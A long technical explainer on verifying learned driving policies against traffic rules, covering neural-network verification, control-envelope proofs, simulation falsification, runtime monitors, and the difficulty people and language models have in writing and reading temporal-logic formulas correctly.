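To rerun old scenes after changing a rulebook, a team needs software that can evaluate every rule on the policy's behavior. The rules are about pedestrians, gaps and rights of way, but a learned policy may receive only camera pixels, or numbers that engineers have rescaled to suit the network. Someone has to define the experts' terms using those inputs, and if the definitions are wrong, a successful check doesn't show that the policy follows the rules the experts intended.

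### Why "brake for a pedestrian" is not a condition on pixels

A network verifier is a program that takes a network's weights and a statement of the form "for every input that meets these conditions, the output meets those". It tries to prove the statement or find a counterexample. The conditions must be written as arithmetic on the inputs. For example, if the seventh input is the distance to the nearest pedestrian, "a pedestrian is within 20 m" is a simple inequality.

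A camera image has no such input. Even a small grey image of 112 by 112 pixels has 12,544 brightness values, and hundreds of them change when a pedestrian takes one step. Images of a person in a dark coat at night and a person in a white shirt at noon may have hardly any values in common, while an image of a life-size advertisement on the side of a bus can match one of a real person almost exactly. This is why Seshia and colleagues doubted that anyone could specify perception formally.

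Engineers therefore usually verify local robustness. They take one image, allow every pixel to change slightly, and try to prove that the output barely changes. If the image shows a pedestrian and the network brakes, the proof covers near-copies of that image but not other images of pedestrians. A network that fails to brake can pass the same check if it also fails to brake on the near-copies.

Even local robustness can be hard to establish. Bukhari, Flinkow and colleagues (2024), in *Creating a Formally Verified Neural Network for Autonomous Navigation*, trained a network of 234,136 parameters to find the centre of a Lego road from a toy car's camera. Several verifiers failed to process the network or gave no answer. One tool returned bounds, but when each value in the normalised image could change by 0.001, it established only that the predicted horizontal position of the road's centre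 lay between 9 and 107 on a scale of 112. With changes of 0.01, the bounds covered the whole image. The network's true range may be much narrower, but bounds this wide are useless as a guarantee.

The mismatch also affects networks with very few inputs. Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues call it the embedding gap in *Vehicle*, and illustrate it with a car that has to stay on a straight road in a shifting crosswind. The network receives the current and previous readings of the car's sideways position. When both readings are within 3.25 m of the centre, the network's output, plus twice the current reading, minus the previous reading, must lie between −1.25 and 1.25.

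However, the network receives readings rescaled from the range −4 to 4 m to the range 0 to 1. The verifier's query therefore uses 0.90625 in place of 3.25 m, and one half of the requirement becomes a search for inputs where 16*x*₀ − 8*x*₁ + *y*₀ ≤ 2.75. A vehicle engineer could review the requirement in metres but would struggle to spot a mistake in the query. Daggitt and colleagues' tool generates the query from the version in metres, so the engineer has to review only that version. This works because a simple formula converts metres to network inputs, but there is no such formula for converting a pedestrian into pixels.

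### Checking a planner that receives objects

The easiest way to avoid this problem is to check a policy that receives a list of objects, because a verifier can use the distances in the list directly. This splits the original requirement in two. The perception system must list every pedestrian, and the planner must brake for every pedestrian on the list. A proof about the planner covers only the second, so the team still has to test the perception system on real images and estimate how often it misses someone.

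For a camera policy, a team can run a separate perception system alongside and compare the policy's path with the objects that system detects. Software can then check each drive, although this doesn't allow a proof about the network. The perception system should be as independent of the policy as possible, since two systems trained on the same images may miss the same pedestrian.

### Scene graphs

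A scene graph describes one moment as objects joined by relations. For example, an arrow labelled "in" might run from a bicycle to the left lane. The graph adds information that a list of objects leaves out, such as which lane a cyclist is in or which vehicle reached the junction first.

Saha, Woodlief and colleagues (2026), in *STADA*, use SceneFlow, a language for writing rules about such graphs. To check whether a bicycle is ahead, software collects everything that the graph places ahead of the car, keeps only the bicycles, and checks whether any remain. Temporal logic then puts these conditions in order. With the names shortened, their rule for overtaking a bicycle is:

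`behind_bike ∧ safe_distance ∧ F in_front → X( safe_distance U in_front )`

`X` means "at the next moment". If the car is a safe distance behind a bicycle and later ends up in front of it, then starting at the next moment, the car has to keep a safe distance from the bicycle until the car is in front.

Saha and colleagues report that SceneFlow can express 110 of the 114 rules in Virginia's traffic regulations that apply to an automated driver. This is good evidence that the language has the right vocabulary, but someone still has to check each formula against the law. Experts also need to see the thresholds in the relations, since few people would guess that "near" in this system means more than 10 m and at most 16 m away.

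In simulation, software can build the graph from the simulator's record of where everything is. On the road, a perception system has to build it from sensor data, so any mistakes that system makes end up in the graph.

### Limiting the inputs to those the ODD can produce

*Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, published in 2019, describes an attempt to verify a camera network directly. The network, developed by Audi, outputs the next point for the car to steer towards. One requirement was that it should never suggest steering to the far left when the road bends to the right. *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (2019) proceeds as follows:

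1. People label images according to whether the road bends to the right.
2. Engineers train a small detector to predict the label from the values in the Audi network's last layers, rather than from the pixels.
3. They run the Audi network on its training images and record the range of each value in those layers.
4. A verifier searches those ranges for a combination of values that makes the detector report a right-hand bend while the Audi network steers far left.
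5. In the car, a monitor gives a warning whenever a value leaves its recorded range, because the proof doesn't cover that situation.

The recorded ranges stand in for the operational design domain (ODD). When the researchers let every pixel take any value, the verifier always found counterexamples, but experts rejected them because they looked nothing like a road. The training images came from one stretch of the A9 motorway in Germany, in varied weather and from different lanes. With the narrower, recorded ranges, the researchers proved the requirement about steering far left. They could not prove that the network never outputs a straight course when the road bends to the right.

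The verifier ignores any bend that the detector fails to recognise, so the guarantee is only as reliable as the detector. Some detectors did not work. One for vehicles in neighbouring lanes was little better than chance, probably because the Audi network had discarded information that didn't affect its output. The same problem could arise with pedestrians. If a network's last layers contain no information about them, nobody can use those layers to state the requirement, although this would itself be a good reason to worry about the network.

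### From plain English to a verifier query

*Talking with Verifiers* (Elboher, Peleg and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model and an object detector to write queries for a network verifier. One example is "The bird is classified correctly even if its beak is occluded." The language model extracts the object, "bird beak", and the operation, "occlude". The detector draws a box around the beak in a particular photograph, and the user approves or rejects the box. An ordinary network verifier then checks whether any change to the pixels inside the box would change the classification.

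For a car, the sentence might be "the policy still brakes if a parked van hides the pedestrian's legs". Elboher and colleagues tested their method on bird photographs and credit records, so the results may not carry over to traffic. The language models identified objects and operations correctly in 85–100% of requests. The detector found the right part of the bird in at most 55% of cases with any single combination of settings, but in 83% of cases at least one of the combinations tried found it. The user's approval of the box is therefore essential, because a proof about the wrong box, even a correct one, doesn't verify what the user asked for.

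Each proof also concerns a single photograph. The program supports nine image operations, including removing an object, adding noise and changing the brightness, but none involves time. A driving examiner could use this method to check whether a policy still recognises a partly hidden pedestrian, but not whether it waits until the crossing is clear.

### Proving that a car cannot hit the one ahead

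In the ABZ'25 case study, a shared problem for formal methods researchers, a neural network controls a car on a motorway. The network receives the positions and speeds of up to five cars, which avoids the difficulty with pixels. Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025) studied the single-lane version in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*. KeYmaera X is a theorem prover for systems that combine computer decisions with continuous motion.

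Their model contains two cars and makes these assumptions:

- The cars stay in one straight lane, never reverse and never exceed a fixed top speed.
- The other car may choose any acceleration at any moment, within fixed limits on how hard it can brake and accelerate.
- The network's car makes a new decision at least every *T* seconds, though not necessarily at regular intervals.
- It can always brake at a rate of *b* or more.
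- It knows both cars' positions and speeds exactly.
- The drive does not start in a position where a crash may already be unavoidable.

Instead of modelling one controller, Prebet and colleagues defined a control envelope, which is a set of actions that they could prove safe. Suppose the network's car is behind, travelling at *v*₁, and the other car travels at *v*₂ and can brake at up to *B*. If the network's car would still be moving after *T* seconds, it may choose an acceleration *a* only if the gap is larger than

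*v*₁*T* + ½*aT*² + (*v*₁ + *aT*)²/2*b* − *v*₂²/2*B*.

This is the RSS distance from earlier, except that *a* is now the acceleration the car is about to choose rather than the worst-case acceleration. If the gap is too small for the chosen action, the car must brake. Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 m/s, with *T* = 0.5 seconds, *b* = 6 m/s² and *B* = 8 m/s².

| Action | Gap needed |
|---|---|
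| Accelerate at 2 m/s² | 39 m |
| Keep the same speed | 34 m |
| Brake at 6 m/s² | 19 m |

With a gap of 36 m, the car may keep its speed but not accelerate, and at 25 m it must brake.

The proof works by induction. If the car has enough room to brake at the start of a decision cycle and takes an allowed action, it doesn't hit the other car during the cycle and still has enough room to brake at the end. The same argument applies to the next cycle, so the guarantee holds for a drive of any length. KeYmaera X checked the argument with the braking rates and times left as symbols, so a team can insert its own values without redoing the proof. But the proof doesn't cover a car that cuts in from another lane, a situation the earlier distance rule handled with a three-second allowance.

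Prebet and colleagues also proved the case in which the network's car is in front. The fallback in that case is to accelerate away from the car behind. A traffic lawyer might object that the driver behind is responsible for keeping the gap.

### Checking the trained networks against the proof

The proof covers any controller that stays within the envelope. Checking whether a particular network does so is a job for a different kind of tool. According to Daggitt and colleagues, researchers have verified networks of only a few hundred neurons in general-purpose theorem provers, whereas specialised verifiers can handle some properties of networks with up to millions of neurons. Prebet and colleagues therefore derived an arithmetic test from the envelope and used a verifier called NCubeV to search for states in which the network's choice failed the test.

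They first found that the networks supplied with the case study did not match its written description. The action "brake" always slows a moving car in the description, but in the supplied version it lowered a target speed by one step, so a car travelling at 10 m/s with a target of 20 m/s would accelerate to 15 m/s on "brake". The proof didn't apply to such a car, so they trained a new network whose actions matched the description.

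NCubeV found 14,917 regions where the new network makes unsafe choices. Simulations that started from these regions produced 538 crashes in the simulator's ordinary traffic. The car could have avoided all of these crashes by braking. When the car ahead braked hard, the simulations produced 3,593 crashes. The simulated drivers used in training rarely braked hard, so the network had little opportunity to learn how to respond.

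Prebet and colleagues then trained a second network, with two layers of 16 neurons, and included far more emergency braking in the training. It completed 1,000 test drives behind a hard-braking car without a crash. NCubeV still found 11,059 regions where the network made unsafe choices. Simulations from those regions led to 4,852 crashes in ordinary traffic and 8,713 behind a hard-braking car. A team that stopped after the 1,000 test drives could easily have concluded that the network was safe.

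The proof also exposed a fault in the simulator. In 181 of the ordinary-traffic cases and 40 of the hard-braking ones, the car crashed even when it made an emergency stop, which the proof had ruled out. The simulator moves cars in small jumps. When the researchers made the jumps smaller, these crashes disappeared, but almost all the crashes caused by the network's actions remained.

### Searching simulated scenes for failures

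When a proof isn't feasible, a team can still use falsification. Chang and colleagues used the MetaDrive simulator to test a rule-based planner that follows a given path and a policy trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with a reward). They ran the tests on 200 everyday scenes and 27 near-accidents based on collision reports from California.

Each scene is a short program with ranges for some quantities, such as 7 to 10 m/s for another car's speed. The falsifier picks values, runs the simulation, scores the drive against the rulebook and uses the score to choose the next values. It ran each scene 30 times. Each run takes about 20 seconds, so testing one driver on all 227 scenes takes around 38 hours, which is short enough that a team could repeat the test after every major change.

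The table gives the share of runs in which the driver broke at least one rule, followed by the average error value. Chang and colleagues rescaled the error value so that 0 means the driver broke no rules and 1 means the driver broke all of them.

| Scenes | Rule-based planner | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday, vehicles only | 76.6%, 0.127 | 96.9%, 0.134 |
| Everyday, with pedestrians or cyclists | 86.4%, 0.124 | 97.7%, 0.161 |
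| Near-accident, vehicles only | 99.3%, 0.470 | 96.5%, 0.252 |
| Near-accident, with pedestrians or cyclists | 98.0%, 0.265 | 92.7%, 0.105 |

The percentages are less alarming than they look, partly because the rules include passenger comfort, so a jerky but harmless drive counts as a failure. The falsifier is also designed to find bad cases, so the percentages don't estimate how often either driver would break a rule on the road. The error values are more informative. The learned policy did slightly worse than the planner in everyday scenes but much better in near-accidents, so testing only in everyday traffic would have reversed their ranking.

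Individual failures are more useful to a developer than averages. In one scene, the car was going straight through a junction while an oncoming car turned left across its path. In one run, it failed to give way and hit the other car. In another, it swerved and avoided the collision but left the drivable area. A developer who saw only the first run might fix it by making the car more likely to swerve, and so cause the second failure more often.

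### Generating tests from the rule itself

Even a large set of scenes may never test a particular rule. An "if … then" rule holds automatically on any drive where the "if" part never happens, so a car that never overtakes a cyclist satisfies any such rule about overtaking cyclists. STADA therefore builds scenes from the rule's condition.

It begins by listing the ways the condition can come true. One of Saha and colleagues' rules applies when the car becomes too close to a moving vehicle ahead in its lane. "Becomes" means that at least one of three conditions was previously false: the car was too close, it was in the same lane, or it was behind. There are seven combinations of false conditions, and four are physically possible. A car can trigger the rule by catching up with a lorry or by changing lane into a small gap behind one, and avoiding each takes different skills.

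For each combination, STADA builds two starting scenes and plans two sets of routes through each. During the simulation, it slows vehicles ahead of the tested car and speeds up those behind so that they stay close enough to interact. It controls the tested policy's route but leaves the driving to the policy.

Saha and colleagues tested STADA with two learned drivers in CARLA, TransFuser++ and InterFuser. It reached 12 of the 15 feasible combinations with each driver. The best alternative, which placed ten times as many vehicles at random, reached five, a number STADA passed within about 10 to 12 simulations. Adding more traffic is a poor substitute partly because crowded roads leave no room to change lanes.

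STADA missed some combinations. One rule required two vehicles to enter a junction in the same simulation frame, which lasts a twentieth of a second. No method produced this, and it would almost never happen in real drives. When the researchers replaced "at the next moment" with "eventually", STADA reached the situation with both drivers. Another rule concerned overtaking in the opposing lane, which neither driver would do because their training had not included it.

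These results measure how many situations the tests reached, not how often the drivers broke the rules in those situations. A team still has to check the "then" part of each rule on the resulting traces.

### Monitoring on the road

A runtime monitor can use scene graphs to check the real scene around the car. In *Abstract Scene Graphs* (2025), Saxena, Westphal and Fränzle draw each rule as a small graph with limits attached. In one example, a car must pass an obstacle by using the oncoming lane of a street with a 30 km/h speed limit. The car must keep at least 5 m from the obstacle as it pulls out and 2 m as it passes, and at least 30 m from any oncoming vehicle during both phases. The required distance from an oncoming vehicle falls to 20 m as the car moves back into its lane.

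The monitor builds a graph of the current scene, looks for a part that matches the drawing, and then checks the distances. A driving examiner can read the drawing without knowing formal logic, and might well question the numbers, since two vehicles approaching each other at 30 km/h each close a gap of 30 m in 1.8 seconds.

The method is at an early stage. Searching for a match can take too long when the graph is large, which Saxena and colleagues acknowledge limits its use in a moving car. Their algorithm also assumes that there is at most one match, so with two oncoming vehicles, it might check the distance to the one further away. It reports a violation whenever it finds no match, even if the street has no obstacle and the rule doesn't apply. A team would need to separate the rule's condition from its duty, as in the earlier formulas.

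Checking the order of events is easier. Software can translate a SceneFlow formula into a finite automaton, a set of states and the transitions between them. The monitor then only has to store the current state and update it at each time step, however long the drive has lasted.

A monitor can also override unsafe choices. Prebet and colleagues used the test from their proof to do this in two ways. One version replaced any unsafe choice with braking. The other, known as a shield, chose the safe action that the network rated most highly. They tried both with the first network, in 1,000 drives where the car ahead braked hard and the network's car had only its minimum braking power. The network crashed in 996 drives without help and in none with either version, although the network itself was no more reliable.

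This arrangement suits a learned policy because nobody has to verify the network itself. It does require a fallback that is always safe. Braking works as that fallback in a single lane if the car starts with enough room, but it may not be safe when the car is halfway across a junction.

### Checking a policy from the outside

A regulator often has no access to a manufacturer's network and must judge the vehicle by what it does. *ROVER* (Sakano, An et al., 2025) proposes a procedure for this situation. The regulator writes requirements in STL, gives each a weight, and calculates its robustness on a set of recorded drives. For each requirement, the regulator reports the average result, the worst result and the average among the drives that failed. If all three are strongly negative, the regulator recommends retraining. If the worst result is far below the typical failure, the regulator asks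 the developer to investigate rare cases.

Sakano and colleagues tested the procedure on a driver trained to play the video game *Mario Kart* and on a small wheeled robot. After the first evaluation, they changed the training rewards and evaluated the new policies in the same way.

| Requirement | Satisfied before | Satisfied after |
|---|---|---|
| Game: stay below 90 km/h | 30% | 83% |
| Game: return to the track within 60 time steps | 8% | 99% |
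| Game: do not accelerate until a sharp turn has ended | 87% | 95% |
| Robot: turn gently again within 50 steps of a sharp turn | 9% | 36% |
| Robot: reach the goal within 800 steps | 18% | 54% |
| Robot: move away from an obstacle within 50 steps | 45% | 67% |

The average improvement in this table is 39.5 percentage points. The paper gives 43.8, apparently because it counts the improvement in the robot's turning as 53 points rather than 27.

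Reporting the severity of failures separately from their frequency revealed two problems that a regulator looking only at pass rates would have missed. The retrained game driver stayed off the track too long in only one of 100 drives, but that failure was as severe as the worst one before retraining. On the rule about accelerating, failures became rarer but more severe on average.

The main weakness is the choice of drives. The game driver drove the same empty track before and after retraining, and Sakano and colleagues leave rare events and coverage to other methods. Even if a policy passed all 100 drives, its failure rate could plausibly be as high as about 3%, and that estimate would apply only to drives like those in the sample. Prebet and colleagues' second network shows that even 1,000 successful drives can be misleading. A regulator could therefore choose the scenes with a tool like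 STADA, which requires control of the policy's route but not access to its weights.

### What each check requires

| Check | Guarantee | Access to the policy | Scale reached | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of a control envelope | No collision on a drive of any length, for any controller that stays inside the envelope | None | Two cars in one lane | The other car stays within its limits, and the measurements are exact |
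| Verification of a network against the envelope | Every choice is safe, or a list of regions where it is not | Full access to the weights | Two layers of 16 neurons, with up to five cars | The same as for the envelope, and the inputs mean what the query says |
| Verification around one image | The output stays the same under the stated changes to that image | Full access to the weights | An 18-layer bird classifier | Someone has identified the right part of the image |
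| Falsification | Actual failures, but no guarantee if it finds none | Ability to run the policy in simulation | 227 scenes, 30 runs each | The simulator is realistic enough |
| Tests generated from a rule | A record of which situations the tests reached | Ability to run the policy and set its route | Eight traffic rules and two learned drivers | The simulator and the scene graphs are accurate |
| Runtime monitor | A verdict on the current drive, and prevention if a safe fallback exists | The policy's outputs, or only the car's movements | 1,000 simulated drives in one lane | The sensors detect everything that the rule mentions |
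| Regulator's evaluation of traces | Frequency and severity of violations in the sample | Recorded drives only | 100 drives of a game driver | The sample resembles real use |

A team can use different checks for different rules. For following distance, it can put the proved envelope in the car as a monitor. A monitor would not work for the fallen scooter rider, because braking may come too late. For that rule, the team would do better to generate scenes in which the rider falls at many distances and the other lane is sometimes empty and sometimes occupied.

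## Checking that the formula says what the expert meant

The checks in the previous section all take the formula as given, so they can miss an engineer's mistranslation of an examiner's rule. Experiments suggest that showing the examiner the formula and asking whether it is right works badly as a safeguard, even when the reader has some training in logic.

### How well people read formulas

Researchers often recommend temporal logic partly because people can supposedly read it. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, collected 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that made such claims. None had tested the claim on anyone except its own authors.

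Siu and colleagues then tested 62 adults. Participants saw a small grid on which a blue team had to fetch a flag and bring it home while avoiding any red players, who stood still. Each grid came with an STL specification, and participants had to decide whether every path that satisfied it would win the game. They could answer that every such path wins, that some permitted path loses, or that no path can satisfy the specification. Everyone judged 30 cases and earned more for more correct answers.

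The average score was 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Half of the specifications were valid, so someone who always answered yes would have scored about 50%.

Participants usually recognized valid specifications, but they also usually approved those that allowed a losing path. Siu and colleagues suspect that people looked for one winning path and stopped when they found it. A reviewer of driving rules could easily make the same mistake by picturing a car that drives well under the rule and never looking for one that complies but drives badly.

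Participants who were more familiar with formal methods, the mathematical techniques for specifying and checking systems, tended to score higher, but the correlation was weak (0.28). The 13 who knew the subject best were very confident whether they were right or wrong. Replacing the symbols with English, or arranging the formula as a decision tree, did not significantly change accuracy. Participants preferred the English version, so the fact that an expert likes a paraphrase is poor evidence that they have checked it properly.

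Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), from the same laboratory, then tried a teaching method in *STL: Still Tricky Logic*. They gave 55 adults a similar game with two possible answers, so guessing would score 50%. A control group just read each specification. Two other groups had to draw paths before answering. To approve a specification, they drew three paths that complied with it and won the game, and to reject it, they drew one that complied and lost. For one of these groups, software checked that the paths complied.

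| Group | Average score | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Reading only | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Drawing paths | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Drawing paths, with software checking them | 67% | 40 minutes |

The differences in score were not statistically significant. Without the software, 34% of the paths broke the specification they were supposed to satisfy. Drawing correct paths did not prevent wrong approvals either, presumably because three winning paths look like good evidence. One participant took a better approach by imagining that the robot was "suicidal" and trying to get caught.

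Neither game resembles driving, and most participants were new to both the game and the notation. Siu and colleagues decline to apply their figures to people who check real robots. A driving examiner knows what bad driving looks like, which should help them find a bad drive that the formula permits. But knowledge of the subject can also mislead. Siu and colleagues cite experiments by Rick Vinter in which trained computer scientists, reading specifications about real-world things, relied on everyday reasoning about those things. An examiner who reads `safe_gap` may well think of two seconds, even if the engineers used a different number. The bias towards approval is more likely to carry over than the exact scores, because it also appears in Vinter's experiments and in a separate set of surveys on LTL.

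### How a driving rule gets misread

Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) at Brown University ran those surveys. Two of them had attended a research talk where the speaker made a mistake while introducing LTL, and nobody else in the room seemed to notice. They then surveyed students on a logic course and 29 researchers who already knew some LTL.

| Task | Students, 2021 | Researchers, 2021 | Students, 2022 |
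|---|---|---|---|
| Translating a formula into English | 23% wrong | 15% wrong | 24% wrong |
| Translating English into a formula | 47% wrong | 28% wrong | 47% wrong |

Their catalogue of misconceptions applies directly to traffic rules. Take the rule "If somebody is on the crossing ahead, the car must stand still until they have left it." An engineer might write:

`G( person → (standstill U ¬person) )`

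This follows the sentence almost word for word, but it gives some surprising verdicts.

| Drive | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody uses the crossing, and the car speeds across it | Satisfied | The condition never comes true |
| The car waits, the person leaves, and the car stays where it is for another minute | Satisfied | "Until" doesn't require the car to move off afterwards |
| The car waits properly, but the recording ends with the person still on the crossing | Violated | "Until" requires the person to leave eventually |
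| Somebody steps out when the car is 60 m away at 30 mph, and it brakes and stops well short | Violated | The car was still moving when the person stepped out |

Greenman and colleagues found people making mistakes of each kind. Several participants read a formula that means "whenever the red light is on, it goes off and then comes on again" as describing a light that blinks forever, although a light that never comes on also satisfies it. Half of the 2021 students, and nine of the 11 in 2022, forgot that the second part of "until" has to happen. Others thought the first part had to stop being true when the second began. Some assumed a requirement after an arrow starts at the next moment, but it starts immediately.

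The most common mistake in writing formulas was leaving out the "always" operator, `G`. Without it, the crossing rule applies only to the first reading of the trace. If the crossing is empty when the recording starts, the car can satisfy the formula even if it later drives at someone who steps onto the crossing.

### What software can check without knowing the law

Software can find some faults without any knowledge of what the experts meant. One is a contradiction between rules. A chapter in the proceedings edited by Borges and colleagues gives the pattern to look for: the conditions of two rules can hold together, but the duties can't. Consider these two rules:

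- **Rule A:** When the gap ahead is under 39 m, the car brakes at 4 m/s² or more.
- **Rule B:** When another vehicle is less than 10 m behind, the car brakes at no more than 2 m/s².

Each rule is reasonable alone. An engineer can check them together with an SMT solver, a program that either finds values satisfying a list of logical and arithmetic conditions or proves that there are none. Given only the conditions that trigger the two rules, the solver might return a gap of 30 m ahead and 8 m behind, so both rules can apply at once. When the engineer adds what the rules require, the braking rate must be at least 4 and at most 2, and the solver reports that no such rate exists. The rules therefore conflict whenever a car cuts in while a lorry is following closely, and the experts have to rank them or write an exception.

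The engineer has to ask the solver about that situation specifically. If the engineer asks only whether some drive satisfies both rules, the solver can return a drive on an empty road.

Other contradictions depend on physics. Suppose one rule forbids passing a red light and another forbids braking harder than 3 m/s². A car travelling at 13 m/s, 20 m from a light that has just turned red, needs to brake at about 4.2 m/s². A solver without a model of motion will find no conflict, because it can let the car stop instantly. *A Consistency Analysis Method for Traffic Sequence Charts* (Becker, 2024) therefore approximates the car's possible movements twice, once allowing more than a real car can do and once allowing less. Rules that conflict under the first approximation also conflict for a real car, and rules that some drive satisfies under the second are compatible.

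Becker's rules are drawings, which should suit people who don't read logic. A Traffic Sequence Chart shows the situation that triggers a rule and, beside it, what must then happen. Symbols stand for vehicles, arrows show distances, a crossed-out box marks an area that must be empty, and an hourglass sets a time limit. Software translates the chart into formulas, and the position of each symbol affects what the rule means. If an examiner happens to draw a cyclist slightly behind a van, the rule may apply only to cyclists behind vans. Siu and colleagues' decision trees were also supposed to be easier to read than formulas, so a team should test its charts on examiners before relying on them.

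A second fault is a rule that can never apply. *TR2MTL* (Manas and colleagues) gives the example of a rule about giving way that begins "At roundabouts and crossroads". If a translator copies the "and" into the formula, the rule applies only to a car that is at a roundabout and a crossroads simultaneously, so every drive passes. The solver can detect this by searching for a drive that meets the condition and finding none, but someone must first specify that no place is both a roundabout and a crossroads.

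A rule may also demand something that no vehicle can guarantee. The crossing rule does, but a check for contradictions would miss this because the rule can be satisfied on a drive where nobody steps out. A realisability check treats other road users as opponents who may do anything the assumptions allow, and tests whether the car can still comply. The crossing rule fails this check because a moving car can't be at a standstill the instant somebody steps out. Even a parked car can't guarantee compliance, since the person might never leave.

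The team could instead forbid the car from entering the crossing while somebody is on it, and assume that nobody steps out when the car is within its stopping distance of the crossing. A car that never moves satisfies this version, so the check is informative only if another rule requires the car to make progress.

Wan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Consistency and Correctness Verification of Digital Traffic Rules*, write Chinese traffic rules in MTL, build a finite automaton for each one, and use software to check whether the two versions agree. This catches slips in either version, but if one person misreads the law and then writes both, the versions will agree and the check will miss the error.

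A formula can pass basic logical checks and still mean the wrong thing. *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) describes an automatic translator from English into LTL. Of its formulas, 86.2% were well formed, possible to satisfy and not trivially true, but only 27.8% had the intended meaning. At least 58% of the formulas therefore passed these checks but had the wrong meaning.

### Translation by language models

TR2MTL (2024) was an early attempt to translate traffic law into formulas. Manas and colleagues gave GPT-4 a list of operators, two worked examples and an instruction to reason step by step. GPT-4 translated 73% of the rules correctly, compared with 44% when the examples showed no reasoning. Every formula was grammatical. The most common errors were wrong connectives, such as "and" for "or", followed by wrong predicates.

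The 73% figure depends on what counts as correct. Manas and colleagues built the set of 50 rules and reference formulas themselves, mainly from the StVO and the Vienna Convention. They replaced vague phrases beforehand, so the hardest part of the translation was done before the model received the rules. For example, the StVO limits drivers to a speed at which they keep control of the vehicle, and the paper gives a speed below the maximum limit as a more concrete phrase. A model that matched this reference exactly would produce a rule that allows any speed below the limit, even on ice.

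Zin, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation*, kept the vague wording. They had GPT-4.1, by then an old model, translate 20 rules about solid white lines from German court decisions into Prolog, a programming language made of logical rules. The model translated 15 of the 20 correctly when the prompt made it identify who must do what, then describe the scene, and only then write code. When given 19 worked examples instead, it got 12 right from ordinary English and 11 from a simplified English intended to be less ambiguous.

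The methods differ by only a few rules. None captured the rule that a driver must not start to overtake where the lane is too narrow to do so without crossing the line. The model wrote `safe_distance` without defining "safe". It also tended to turn "Stop until the light turns green" into a permanent prohibition, partly because Prolog has no operators for time.

Timing errors also occur outside driving. *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025) reports that GPT-4o, given no examples, correctly translated only 49 of 112 requirements from two aerospace systems. One of its translations required an output to change the moment the system entered a mode, much like the crossing rule that demands an instant standstill. *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (2026) tested several models on 1,475 formulas. Success fell as the formulas grew larger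 and their temporal operators more deeply nested, while the length of the English had a less consistent effect. Reviewers should therefore check rules with several stages most carefully, even if the sentences are short.

Newer models do better on short sentences. Saha, Woodlief and colleagues (2026), in *NEUROSTAR*, the group behind STADA, use Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi K2.5 in a system that compares what formulas do:

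1. The two models, each at two settings for randomness, write four candidate formulas.
2. Software turns each formula into an automaton and finds short traces that some candidates accept and others reject.
3. A language model judges whether each of these traces fits the English.
4. The models revise their formulas using the judgements, and the process repeats until the candidates are close enough.

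The system got 96.4% right on a set of robot instructions without ambiguous wording. Single models given five examples averaged 93.4%, so most of the improvement over older results probably comes from better models and cleaner tests.

The tests needed cleaning. In one popular benchmark, Saha and colleagues found that 76 of the 100 test items also appeared in the training examples. Across four benchmarks, they removed 18 pairs whose reference formula was wrong, trivial or unsuitable for finite traces. *LTLGuard* (2026) reports a benchmark sentence containing the words "if is exceeds, it allow two timestamps to recover", which its researchers couldn't interpret even with the reference formula.

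Traffic law is also much harder than the benchmarks. The robot instructions average nine words, while sections of Virginia's driving code average 273. The four candidates all meant the same thing for 87% of the instructions but only 25% of the Virginia sections.

No reference formulas exist for these 108 sections, so Saha and colleagues used a weaker test. For each of 106 formulas, software produced one of the shortest traces that violated it, and members of the team judged whether that trace also broke the law. They judged that it did in 89 cases, or 84%. This test can reveal a formula that forbids legal driving, but not one that permits illegal driving. For example, a section listing several kinds of aggressive driving became "never drive aggressively", with no definition of "aggressively". The test would not flag this formula, because anyone who violates it has broken the law, but nobody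 can use it to judge a drive.

### Models as drafters

The best argument for using models to write formulas is that people are also bad at it. In Greenman and colleagues' study, researchers got 28% of their formulas wrong on short sentences about coloured lights. The tests of people and models differ too much for a direct comparison, but a current model may well match a trained person on a short, clear rule. Manas and colleagues add that correcting a draft is easier than starting from nothing. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) concludes that models given only a few examples are already accurate enough to be useful in practice. It also takes little effort to get several drafts from a model, and where they disagree, the rule itself may be ambiguous.

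The objection is that a wrong formula is harder to catch when it reads fluently. The same paper describes a wrong formula that looked like an ordinary "if this, then that" requirement but was true in the wrong circumstances. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) warns that a checker using a wrong formula can report no violations for an unsafe plan and give false assurance.

One of Saha and colleagues' own examples shows how this can happen. Virginia drivers must pull over for an approaching emergency vehicle and stay there until it has passed, unless a police officer directs otherwise. With the names shortened, the system's formula is:

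`G( ambulance ∧ ¬officer → F( pulled_over ∧ ((pulled_over U released) ∨ G pulled_over) ) )`

Here `ambulance` means an emergency vehicle is approaching with its lights and siren on, and `pulled_over` means the car has stopped at the edge of the road, clear of any junction. `released` means no such vehicle is still approaching, or an officer is directing traffic. Saha and colleagues present the formula to illustrate the system's strengths, and parts of it are good. It handles the officer correctly, and it does not fail a car for waiting too long.

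But the `F` has no time limit, the same weakness as in the earlier overtaking rule. A car that ignores the ambulance, finishes its journey and parks at the kerb satisfies the formula, because by then it has pulled over and no ambulance is approaching. The human judges could not have discovered this, because they saw only a drive that the formula rejected.

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) recommends treating foundation models as assistants whose output needs independent checks. These include whether a specification can be satisfied, whether each part traces back to a requirement, and whether it agrees with the system's observed behavior. These checks are sensible, but the ambulance formula can be satisfied and every part of it traces back to the statute, so someone who knows how to drive still has to examine what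 it permits.

### Reviewing drives instead of formulas

An examiner can judge the ambulance drive in seconds without reading any logic. A review can therefore leave the formula to the software and ask experts only about driving:

1. **Collect verdicts first.** Before anyone writes the formula, experts judge a few drives for each rule and record their reasons.
2. **Write at least two drafts.** People or models produce them separately, and software checks them for contradictions, conditions that never come true and duties that no car can fulfil.
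3. **Find the disagreements.** Software generates drives that one draft accepts and another rejects.
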